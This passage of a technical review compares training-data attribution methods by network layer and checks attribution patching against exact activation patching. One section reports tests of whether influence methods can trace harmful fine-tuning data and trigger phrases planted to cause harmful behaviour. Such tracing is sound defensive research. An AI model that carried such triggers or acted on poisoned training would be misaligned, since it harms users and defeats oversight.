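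DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a cheap approximation to influence functions. An influence function computes $g'^{\top}H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because a small move in those directions already costs a lot. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large model. DataInf replaces $H$ with the average of $g_z g_z^{\top}$ over the $n$ training examples $z$ and adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal. It then averages the inverses of the individual matrices instead of inverting their average. Each of those inverses has a simple formula, which gives

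$$\mathrm{DataInf}(z_0, z') = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g'\cdot g - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\frac{(g'\cdot g_z)(g_z\cdot g)}{\lambda + \lVert g_z\rVert^2}\right]$$

where $g$ is the gradient for the training example $z_0$. (Vitel and Chhabra print the formula without the denominator inside the sum, probably by mistake.)

The sum subtracts similarity that the two gradients share with the training set in general. For example, if $\lambda$ is 1 and every training gradient has length 3 and lies along the same line, similarity along that line shrinks to 1 − 9/10 = 1/10 of its size, while similarity in perpendicular directions is unchanged. In principle, this should help when most examples share a few strong features.

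DataInf is more accurate for small sets of weights, which suits LoRA. Vitel and Chhabra could not feasibly run it on the embeddings.

### Win rates by layer

Vitel and Chhabra counted how often one choice of layer led to higher accuracy than another on the same dataset with the same seed. The next table gives these win rates, and each cell lists DataInf, TracIn and cosine influence in that order. Each rate compares layers for one model and one method, so the rates show which layers suit that method. They can't show which method is best.

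| Layers used | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | – / 0.54 / 0.41 | – / 0.44 / 0.42 | – / 0.40 / 0.19 | – / 0.50 / 0.58 |
| First quarter | 0.29 / 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Second quarter | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.40 / 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.42 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 0.29 / 0.37 |
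| Last quarter | 0.55 / 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Output head | 0.36 / 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.09 |

In RoBERTa-Large, DataInf and cosine influence worked best on late attention layers. In Mistral, the first half of the network worked best, and in Qwen, the middle layers mostly did. When Vitel and Chhabra compared all the methods, DataInf on the last quarter of the layers ranked first for RoBERTa-Large, with a win rate of 0.70. For Mistral, DataInf ranked first on the second quarter, at 0.71, closely followed by the first quarter, at 0.69. For Qwen, cosine influence on the second quarter tied for first with DataInf on the first two quarters.

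They link the difference to the models' size and depth, and say later layers work better in smaller models. That doesn't fit Llama, which has the fewest layers of the four but got its best results from layers in its first half. RoBERTa-Large was also trained differently. It learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while the other three learned to predict the next word from the text before it. Because only one of the four models was trained to fill in missing words, the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the type of training or from size and depth.

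The output head ranked last or near last in almost every comparison. For Mistral, Vitel and Chhabra report a gap of 10 to 15% between the best and worst layers, a range that seems to combine results from different attribution methods. Averaged over the eight datasets, their published accuracies are higher for the best attention group than for the output head by 5.0 percentage points with TracIn, 5.9 with DataInf and 8.6 with cosine influence.

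A two-class output head may be especially bad for cosine influence. With only two classes, the errors of two examples point in the same direction if their labels match and in opposite directions if they don't. Because last-layer gradients factor into errors and features, the cosine score is then the cosine similarity of the features, with the sign flipped if the labels differ.

Suppose all examples share such strong features that this similarity is always close to 1, and that 60% of the validation examples have label A. Every training example labelled A would then average about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and every one labelled B about −0.2, whether or not its label was right. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% would mostly remove examples labelled B. This is a guess, but it would explain why Mistral reached only 57.2% on SST-2 after filtering with cosine scores from the output head, compared with 80.8%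 after random removal.

The output head's poor performance also depends on averaging over validation examples. When Vitel and Chhabra replaced the average with a voting scheme, TracIn on Mistral's output head rose from twelfth place to joint first.

### Llama and the random baseline

When Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores, no combination of layer and method beat random removal on Llama. DataInf on the second quarter of the layers only matched random removal's win rate of 0.64. The filters did remove many mislabelled examples, so they must also have removed clean ones that the model needed.

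Average accuracies put this failure in perspective. The next table averages the published results over the eight datasets.

| Training examples removed | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All mislabelled ones, plus some clean ones | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| Lowest DataInf scores, second quarter | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| Random 30% | 76.3 | 73.6 |
| Lowest DataInf scores, output head | 70.0 | 69.8 |

After filtering, Llama and Mistral did almost equally well. The main difference is that Llama was more accurate after random removal, so its filters had a higher baseline to beat. The gains on Mistral were also modest. Its best DataInf layers gained about 2 points over random removal, while perfect knowledge of the wrong labels would have gained more than 8. Filtering by the output head was worse than random removal on both models, so in this experiment choosing the wrong layer lowered accuracy by more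 than choosing the right one raised it.

Vitel and Chhabra also looked at where the mislabelled examples fell in Llama's rankings. Many had very low scores, as they should, but many others had very high ones, so the filter kept them. Vitel and Chhabra suggest that this happened because the model has few layers, but that explanation remains untested.

In a follow-up, they scored Llama's training data using only one of the LoRA matrices for the values, in its eighth or ninth layer. Cosine influence combined with voting then beat random removal, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.009, but plain averaging still didn't. But they had picked these two layers for catching the most flipped labels, and someone cleaning a real dataset wouldn't know which labels were wrong. The follow-up therefore shows that Llama's gradients contain a usable signal, but it doesn't show that a user could have found that signal.

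### Cancellation and accuracy after filtering

Yeh and colleagues' cancellation hypothesis predicts that layers with a high cancellation ratio give worse influence scores. Vitel and Chhabra measured this ratio for RoBERTa-Large, Llama and Mistral and correlated it with accuracy after filtering.

The embeddings had the lowest average ratio in all three models (2.2, 2.9 and 3.5), in line with the 2022 results. But the hypothesis requires a negative rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy within each group of layers, and the correlations were weak. They ranged from −0.3 for the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large to 0.3 for those of Llama, and most of the other values were close to zero.

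The experiment could detect a good predictor of accuracy. In the same analysis, when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores, the share of mislabelled examples that a filter caught correlated with accuracy at 0.4 to 0.7.

The layers of Llama provide an even clearer counterexample. The average ratio falls from 8.4 in the first quarter of the layers to 5.8, 4.4 and 4.0 in the next three, and it is 3.1 at the output head. The filters got worse towards the output, although under the hypothesis they should have improved. The output head had the lowest win rates despite having almost the lowest ratio in the model.

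A difference in measurement weakens the test. Llama's embeddings never moved, so the original ratio, which divides by the distance moved, would have been infinite. Vitel and Chhabra estimated it at a single checkpoint, presumably dividing by the size of the summed gradients instead. This measures how much the gradients would cancel in one step at that checkpoint, but misses cancellation between different stages of training, which the 2022 measure includes.

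### A theorem about high-cancellation weights

Vitel and Chhabra also prove a result about two weights, the second with a much higher cancellation ratio than the first. Under an assumption discussed below, the TracIn scores of a noisy and a clean training example are further apart for some validation example when computed from both weights than from the first alone.

For example, if the gradients on one weight are −1 for the noisy example and 2 for the clean one, the cancellation ratio is 3/1 = 3. If the gradients on a second weight are −3 and 3, they cancel completely and the ratio is infinite. But the gap between two scores depends on the difference between the gradients, which is 3 on the first weight and 6 on the second. A weight with high cancellation can therefore separate the two examples strongly.

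Whether it separates them in the right direction depends on the validation example. The table shows the effect of varying that example's gradient on the second weight, with its gradient on the first weight fixed at 1.

| Validation gradient on the second weight | Noisy example's score | Clean example's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second weight left out | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −4 | 5 | 9 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
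| −2 | 5 | −4 | 9 |

At a gradient of 1, including the second weight triples the gap to 9 and makes the noisy example easier to find. At −0.5, the gap disappears. At −2, the gap is again 9, but the noisy example has the higher score, so a filter would delete the clean one. Under the theorem, this is still an improvement because the gap is defined as an absolute distance.

The proof is by contradiction. If the second weight never widened the gap, the gradients on the two weights would need to have opposite signs for every validation example. Vitel and Chhabra rule this out because the gradients "typically" have the same sign for at least some examples. That is a reasonable expectation about real models, but it doesn't follow from the theorem's premises.

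Even with that assumption, the theorem shows only that a helpful validation example exists. A filter averages over hundreds of validation examples, and the theorem doesn't determine how many of them help or by how much. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that including the weight can also narrow the gap. The theorem refutes the claim that high-cancellation weights always do harm, but not the weaker claim that they usually do. The correlations are better evidence against the weaker claim.

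The two-example model that Yeh and colleagues used to motivate their hypothesis already satisfies the theorem's conclusion. In it, including the bias widens the gap between the two examples' scores from 1 to 3. They considered this an error, but a wider gap between examples with opposite labels may be what is needed for finding wrong labels.

### How far the results conflict

In the 2026 paper *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, the embeddings had a higher win rate than the output head in all eight comparisons that include both, although the title suggests a direct contradiction of Yeh and colleagues. The margin was tiny only for cosine influence on Qwen. With voting instead of averaging, the two were almost level for TracIn on Mistral. The stronger disagreement is about the layers in between, which often did better than either the embeddings or the output head. Yeh and colleagues had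 not tested those layers in a transformer.

The scoring method also explains part of the difference. Yeh and colleagues ran only TracIn on the embeddings, since influence functions needed too much computation there and representer points work only on the last layer. In the filtering experiments, TracIn's results came closest to the 2022 pattern. On RoBERTa-Large, its win rate was highest at the embeddings and lowest at the output head. On Llama and Mistral, the top-ten embedding version had win rates of 0.56 and 0.58, about the same as those of the best attention layers. RoBERTa-Large's late layers did best only with DataInf and cosine influence.

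Case deletion tests how well a score identifies the few training examples behind one prediction, and a shared word can help identify them. Vitel and Chhabra instead used one ranking for the whole validation set to remove up to 1,350 of 4,500 examples. They had flipped labels at random, so the words in an example carried no information about whether its label was wrong. An embedding score's ability to match content therefore helps little in this test.

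These models were also fine-tuned differently, with LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights, so Yeh and colleagues' claim about cancellation does not cover them. As in the 2022 experiment, the frozen embeddings could serve only as a measure of similarity, though they still did best in that experiment.

How well a score finds wrong labels is also an imperfect measure of how well it estimates influence. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) describes a similar test, with 20% of labels flipped in five GLUE datasets, in which uncompressed gradients did not always detect the errors best. The paper suggests that full gradients contain redundant information that interferes with detecting errors. A single layer's gradient could likewise do well because it leaves out such information, whether or not it captures most of an example's effect on the model.

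### Matching instructions by category

In an appendix, Vitel and Chhabra tried a task without wrong labels. They fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral to generate text on three instruction datasets from the DataInf paper, covering grammar, mathematics, and mathematics with written reasoning. Each dataset contains several categories of instruction, and a good influence score should rank training examples from the test example's category above the rest. They also added newer methods, including one that compares activations without using gradients.

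Early layers did consistently worse on this task, and accuracy usually dropped in the last attention layers. The best layer varied with the model, dataset and method, but was mostly between layers 20 and 24.

Vitel and Chhabra take this as confirmation of their main result. It does confirm, without label noise, that the first layers need not be best. But the best layers have moved. Mistral's best layers, 20 to 24, are in the second half of the network, which did much worse than the first half in the filtering experiments. Most of Qwen's are in the last quarter. The appendix therefore does not support preferring early layers in large models, and "middle" has to cover a wide range to fit both results.

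The task also involves no retraining. Two instructions can belong to the same category but have little influence on each other, so a score that measures similarity can do well on this task without estimating influence.

### Layer choice in data selection

Two papers from October 2026 give related evidence from data selection, where researchers pick a small, useful subset from a large pool of fine-tuning examples. Neither repeats the filtering experiments.

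Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, tested individual layers of LLaMA-2-7B. For every third layer, they used its gradients to select training data for a general knowledge test, fine-tuned the model on that data, and measured its accuracy. Layers in the middle of the network gave the highest accuracy. Across five tasks, their method chose layers between 12 and 16 of 32. This range overlaps with the second quarter of the layers, which did well in Mistral, a model of the same depth. In Qwen3-4B, the method chose layers between 18 and 23 of 36.

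On average, selecting data with one middle layer also beat LESS, a leading method that uses gradients from the whole network, by about 0.8 points on LLaMA-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen3-4B. Gu and colleagues suggest that early layers respond too much to wording and late layers too much to output format. Their layer-by-layer retraining covered only one model and one task, so it gives limited support for preferring middle layers in general.

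Output-layer gradients did better in *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the gradients in existing selection methods with gradients from the output layer alone. These need no backward pass. Across four language models and five tasks, the final scores differed from those of LESS by only 1.3 points on average. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Zhang, Wong and colleagues replaced the rewards for half the training problems with coin flips. Of the problems selected with output-layer gradients, 29.7% had these random rewards, close to the 27.3% with full gradients.

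The models in these experiments generate text, and the richer errors at their output layer may explain much of the contrast with the GLUE results. Good selections also didn't require accurate scores for individual examples. When choosing 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, LESS and the output-layer version shared only about 7% of their choices, yet the selected batches pushed the model in related directions. The two methods differed in more than the layer, because LESS used LoRA gradients from four checkpoints after some initial training, while the output-layer version used only the original model.

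## How influence is spread across layers when the whole network is used

Yeh and colleagues considered computing influence using every weight but expected this to be infeasible for larger models. Researchers have since found ways to do it for models with tens of billions of parameters, and some of these methods also measure each layer's contribution to the total.

### One term per layer

With TracIn, the whole-network score is simply the sum of the layers' dot products. Influence functions are more complicated because the matrix of second derivatives, $H$, has entries that link weights in different layers. Such an entry measures how moving one weight changes the gradient on another. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers and

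$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the training gradient is (1, 1) and the test gradient is (1, 0), treating the layers separately gives an influence of 1/2 from the first weight and 0 from the second. Using the full matrix gives 1/3, because the second weight makes part of the adjustment that the first would otherwise make alone.

Large-scale methods usually set the links between layers to zero. This leaves a block-diagonal matrix, with one block $G_l$ for each layer $l$ and zeros everywhere else. To invert it, you invert each block separately, so influence again becomes a sum over layers:

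$$I(z, z') \approx \sum_{l} g_l'^{\top}\,(G_l + \lambda_l I)^{-1}\,g_l$$

Here $g_l$ and $g'_l$ are the training and test gradients on the layer's weights, and $\lambda_l$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. A single-layer estimate omits the other layers' terms, and including them can reverse the whole ranking of training examples. The table gives invented values of these terms for three training examples in a three-layer network.

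| Training example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (last) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | −4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

Ranked by the last layer alone, the examples are in the order C, B, A, the reverse of their order by total influence. Someone using only the last layer would mistake C, the only opponent, for the strongest proponent.

### Measurements on models with up to 52 billion parameters

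Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the first large-scale measurement of these terms in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They studied four pretrained language models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For a given prompt and completion, they looked for the training sequences that most raised the probability of the completion.

Grosse and colleagues included only the MLP weights and treated all others, such as those in attention and the embeddings, as fixed. They acknowledge that this probably missed some influence, although MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. Their "upper layers" are therefore late MLPs and don't include the output layer that last-layer TracIn uses.

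Even one block of the curvature matrix is too big to store. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the block from two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Together they define a set of directions in weight space, and EK-FAC estimates the curvature along each one. For the example matrix, this requires storing about 21 million numbers.

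Another problem was that computing training gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. One remedy was to use TF-IDF to select 10,000 sequences that shared words with the query, but this misses influence between texts with different vocabulary. The other was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients to fit hundreds of them in memory, with negligible error in the scores. They searched at least 10 million unfiltered sequences this way for most of their experiments.

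They then split the layers of the largest model into nine blocks and averaged the influence of the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries. The average was almost the same in every block. Individual queries were much less even:

- For famous quotations and simple facts, influence was mostly in the upper layers.
- For mathematics, programming and translation, it was mostly in the middle layers.
- For role-playing, where the model answered as an AI assistant with wishes of its own, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones.

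The 810-million-parameter model showed similar but less consistent patterns.

Grosse and colleagues also ranked sequences using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the query "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for the lower and upper thirds both contained that phrase, while the top sequence for the middle third discussed the trade deficit, consumer confidence and house prices without using it. They conclude that influence estimates from the final layer alone probably miss important patterns.

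The layer comparison only reordered the 10,000 sequences that had scored highest on all layers together, so it might have missed sequences with high scores in the middle layers and negative scores elsewhere.

The even average spread of influence also depends on how the method scales each layer. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda_l$ in proportion to the layer's average curvature. If every gradient in a layer were ten times larger, its curvature and $\lambda_l$ would both be a hundred times larger, and its term in the sum would stay the same. But the layer's plain dot product, which TracIn uses, would be a hundred times larger, so TracIn scores from the same model could be distributed quite differently across layers.

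Two later works use similar breakdowns. *ExPLAIND* (2025) tracks influence on the loss by layer depth and parameter type during the pretraining of the EuroLLM model. Regularisation (a penalty on large weights) of the output embeddings lowered the loss at first, but its effect changed partway through training. A breakdown at the final checkpoint, like that of Grosse and colleagues, can't show such changes. *Steering by Influence* (2026) keeps the restriction to MLP weights and uses each example's influence at a layer to decide how much that example's activations should count when steering the model towards a concept.

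### Compressing the gradients of every layer

Grosse and colleagues' method must recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries. Storing them would avoid this, but a full gradient is as large as the model. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGRA, which shrinks each layer's gradient before storing it. The gradient of a weight matrix is a table with one row per output and one column per input. LoGRA multiplies this table by a small random matrix on each side, which leaves fewer rows and columns but roughly preserves dot products between gradients.

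*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the result further. In GPT2-small, one of the larger weight matrices has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Reducing both by a factor of four leaves a table of 147,456 numbers. LoRIF approximates this table by the outer product of a list of 768 numbers and a list of 192, so it can store 960 numbers instead. Using more pairs of lists improves the approximation. For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the directions in which each layer's training gradients vary most.

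To measure accuracy, Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT2-small on many random subsets of its data. For each subset, they used the sum of its examples' scores to predict the retrained model's output. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs.

| Method | LDS | Stored data | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
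| LoRIF, largest version | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| Plain dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| RepSim (compares activations) | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

LoRIF comes fairly close to EK-FAC and answers queries about 250 times faster, but a correlation of 0.34 is still modest. In a smaller test, Li, Le and colleagues removed single training examples and retrained with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's correlation with the measured effects was 0.40.

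LoGRA and the plain dot product used gradients of the same size from the same layers, so the difference between 0.312 and 0.058 comes from the curvature correction. Including every layer helped little without that correction.

Li, Le and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining was infeasible at that scale, so they took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and checked whether the query's answer became more likely. LoRIF scored 0.39% on this test and LoGRA scored 0.18%. This is weaker evidence than retraining would give, because one extra step doesn't show how the model would behave if it had never seen those examples.

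### Output-layer gradients compared with all layers

Few experiments compare last-layer and whole-network scores directly on a language model. For the small news classifier described earlier, using all the weights was clearly better than using only the last layer. In the data-selection experiments with *LESSER*, gradients from the output layer did almost as well as full gradients.

Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, tested a hybrid. At every layer, a dot product of parameter gradients factors into a gradient similarity and an activation similarity, as shown earlier. Yang and colleagues keep the activation similarities of all the layers but replace every gradient similarity with the one at the output:

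$$\sum_l (r_l\cdot r'_l)(a_l\cdot a'_l) \quad\longrightarrow\quad (e\cdot e')\sum_l a_l\cdot a'_l$$

They compared both versions at 100 checkpoints during the pretraining of GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters. At each checkpoint they scored a batch of 16 examples. Their reference was the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over many random orders of adding the examples. The hybrid's mean correlation with the Shapley value was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the full sum. The full sum's correlation also varied more and fell to about −0.2 at one point.

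Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise that builds up as gradients pass back through the layers. But TracIn's derivation implies that no shortcut can outperform the full dot product for a small enough step of plain gradient descent. The low correlations probably come from large steps, or from simplifications in the layer-by-layer formula, which neglects the activation function. The experiment suggests that output errors contain much of the information needed to rank examples within a batch. It doesn't test ordinary last-layer influence, because the activations come from every layer, and it involves no retraining.

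### Poor results with every layer included

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and tested influence methods on three tasks. The first was to find the few harmful training examples that had taught the model to answer harmful requests. The second was to find training examples of the same class as a test example. In the third, the training data contained phrases that triggered harmful behaviour, and the methods had to find examples with the same trigger as a test example.

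According to Vitel and Chhabra, these experiments used the default implementations, which average the scores over all layers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked training example for Llama-2 was of the right kind. LiSSA is an older, iterative way to approximate the inverse of $H$.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
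| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion, five classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, ten classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Mathematics, ten classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Five different triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random pick would be right 8% of the time, so the dot product's 0.1% is far worse than chance. Perhaps a few harmless examples with very large gradients ranked highest for nearly every query. RepSim, which uses no gradients, did much better. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes RepSim as comparing only the last token's activations at the final layer.

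RepSim's success here contrasts with its LDS of 0.010 on GPT2-small, where EK-FAC reached 0.394. The models and training differed, but the tasks also measured different things. A method can do well on the class tasks, as on the earlier test of matching instructions by category, mostly by finding similar examples. The harmful-data result is harder to dismiss, because the influence methods missed examples that were responsible for the model's behavior. Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixed data.

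One of three explanations Li, Zhao and colleagues offer is that the curvature correction does almost nothing in a large model, because $H$ is close to zero in most directions and the added constant outweighs it. But the training gradients lie largely in the few directions where $H$ is not close to zero, and the correction made a large difference on GPT2-small. They also suspect that gradients become unreliable as training converges, since accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints.

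Their third explanation is that weight changes don't track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved the weights by 0.13 but had very different effects on safety. Distance alone is a weak test, though, because an influence function also depends on the direction in which the weights move.

Including more layers does not remove these problems. If the estimates for individual layers are poor, summing them can also add up their errors. Vitel and Chhabra point out that averaging across layers can cancel out opposite scores or let one layer with large scores dominate.

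Whole-network gradients can also depend mainly on the format of an answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON, and compared gradients over the whole transformer except its input and output embeddings. After correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in different types of format had a similarity of about 0. This held in eight models. Training on the right format can improve a model's score, so these gradients may still measure influence correctly, but their similarity is poor evidence that two examples teach the same skill.

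Attribution from a single layer may be less sensitive to wording than attribution from the whole network. Gu and colleagues reworded the test questions without changing their content and compared the training data selected before and after. On LLaMA-2-7B, the two selections overlapped by 56% on average with one middle layer and by 48% with LESS, which uses all layers. They had chosen that layer partly for its stability under rewording, so some advantage was expected. Averaging the scores of three or five layers instead of using one improved the fine-tuned model by at most 0.2 percentage points.

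### Large influence and accurate influence

Grosse and colleagues measured the size of each layer's term, which doesn't show how accurate the term is. Suppose one layer gives scores of about ±10 that are mostly noise, and another gives scores of about ±1 that match the results of retraining. A breakdown by size would attribute about 90% of the influence to the noisy layer, although the other layer's scores would rank the examples more accurately.

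Their accuracy checks don't settle this either. They compared total scores with the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the trained model would respond to a change in the data while staying close to its current weights and predictions. EK-FAC matched this function better than plain dot products did, but the comparison didn't test the separate layer terms or the effect of retraining from scratch.

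Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, measured accuracy by location in an image generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings with LoRA, divided the trained weights into 128 groups, and computed attribution accuracy (LDS) from each group's gradients alone. Accuracy varied widely and was highest in two of the blocks that enlarge the image towards the output, while many groups in shallower blocks contributed very little. In a second experiment, the best location depended on which aspect of the image was being traced. Early layers were best at finding training images with the same style, and certain attention components were best for the background.

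A similar experiment on a language model would need one set of retrained models. Researchers could test each layer's score and the sum across layers against that same set. GPT2-small is small enough for this, and methods like LoRIF already compute each layer's term separately.

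## Component attribution compared with exact interventions

Researchers can check attribution patching without retraining any model, by running the exact patches that it approximates.

### The exact effect at each location

Write $M(a)$ for the output score as a function of one activation $a$, with the prompt and the rest of the model held fixed. If a patch changes the activation by $\delta$, the exact effect $\Delta$ and the gradient estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

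$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Activation patching measures $\Delta$ exactly. Unlike retraining, it gives results that don't vary between training runs, and unlike object location, it doesn't assume what the model should have used. The same definition applies to a neuron, a head, a whole layer or the residual stream, at any depth. A fair comparison of layers compares each estimate with the exact effect at the same location.

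Even an exact effect has a narrow meaning, which depends on the direction of the patch. As Nanda explains, putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient for the right answer, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing, so each head looks important only in the first test. If the model needs both heads, each looks important only in the second test.

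### Agreement in GPT-2 Small

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects in GPT-2 Small, using the prompts about John and Mary. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and many later tests also use it. The estimates were good for single heads, for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside them, and for the outputs of nearly all attention and MLP layers. They were poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer, although the general pattern in the residual stream was still recognisable.

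Nanda explains much of this by the size of the patch relative to the residual stream. A head adds one small vector to the stream, so patching it changes the total only slightly. Patching the stream itself replaces everything the model has computed at that position so far, and a linear approximation is less reliable for such a large change.

Layer normalisation makes relative size especially important, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer and again before the output. For example, suppose the stream has two entries, (10, 0), normalisation divides it by its length, and the score is the second normalised entry minus the first. If a patch replaces the stream with (0, 10), the normalised vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the score rises from −1 to 1, an effect of 2.

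The gradient estimate is only 1, half the exact effect. Normalisation removes a vector's length, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. The estimate therefore includes the gain in the second entry but not the loss of the first. For a smaller patch, from (10, 0) to (9, 1), the exact effect is about 0.117 and the estimate is 0.1, an error of about a seventh of the effect.

This problem can occur at any depth. Nanda expected residual stream estimates to be nearly perfect close to the output, where little computation remains, but found that they weren't.

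Attribution may have failed at the first MLP layer for another reason. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to extend the word embedding, and later layers use its output in place of the embedding. Words are discrete, so a point halfway between "John" and "Mary" need not be meaningful, and the gradient at one name may poorly predict the effect of switching to the other.

Nanda guesses that attribution patching works best near the end of a model and worst at the embedding, but the GPT-2 comparison is weak evidence for a general effect of depth. The first attention layer comes before the first MLP layer, so slightly more of the network lies downstream of it, yet its estimates were good.

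The measured agreement also depends on which components are compared. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared a different one-pass method with exact patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods' lists of the 20 most important heads overlapped by 70%, but the rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and small errors could reorder them. Attribution could therefore look unreliable in a layer just because few of its heads are important.

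### Adding scores within and across layers

Gradient scores add up within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each token position. Nanda notes that the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added this way, because the later head's activation can depend on the earlier head's.

Suppose one component outputs $u$, a later component copies it as $v = u$, and the score is $y = u + v$. If $u$ is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, the score differs by 2 between the prompts. Patching $u$ changes the score by 2, because $v$ changes with it. Patching only $v$ changes the score by 1. These effects add up to 3 because both include the contribution that passes through $v$.

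Everything in this example is linear, so the gradient estimates are exact and the double counting happens with exact patching too. High scores in neighbouring layers can come from the same information at two points on its path through the model, so adding up the scores in each half of the model doesn't show how much each half contributes.

Unlike gradient scores, exact effects don't always add up within a layer. If the score is $h_1 h_2$ and both activations go from 0 to 1, patching either one alone does nothing, while patching both raises the score by 1. Both gradient scores are zero, which is correct for each single patch but misses the whole effect of the joint patch. Something similar happens in attention, where a head may need both the right query and the right key. Replacing the full residual stream patches everything in it jointly, which is another reason to expect poor gradient estimates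 there.

### A model without layer normalisation

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from GPT-2 Small to test whether it causes most of the error. They replaced the varying scale in each normalisation step with a fixed number, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model in between so that it could adapt. The final model's loss on held-out web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a control model that kept its normalisation and was fine-tuned for the same number of training steps.

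They then compared exact and estimated effects for the residual stream before each block, using 480 IOI prompts. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all token positions and calculated how much lower the total was without normalisation. Averaged across layers, this improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were slightly worse on average without normalisation, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between layers.

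Another test confirms that the normalisation was successfully removed. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct contribution to the output scores, excluding effects that pass through later layers. It treats the final normalisation as a fixed scale. Its average error was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without normalisation. The final normalisation is the only non-linear step on the direct path, so removing it made the method exact. Attribution patching also covers paths through attention and MLP layers, which remained non-linear.

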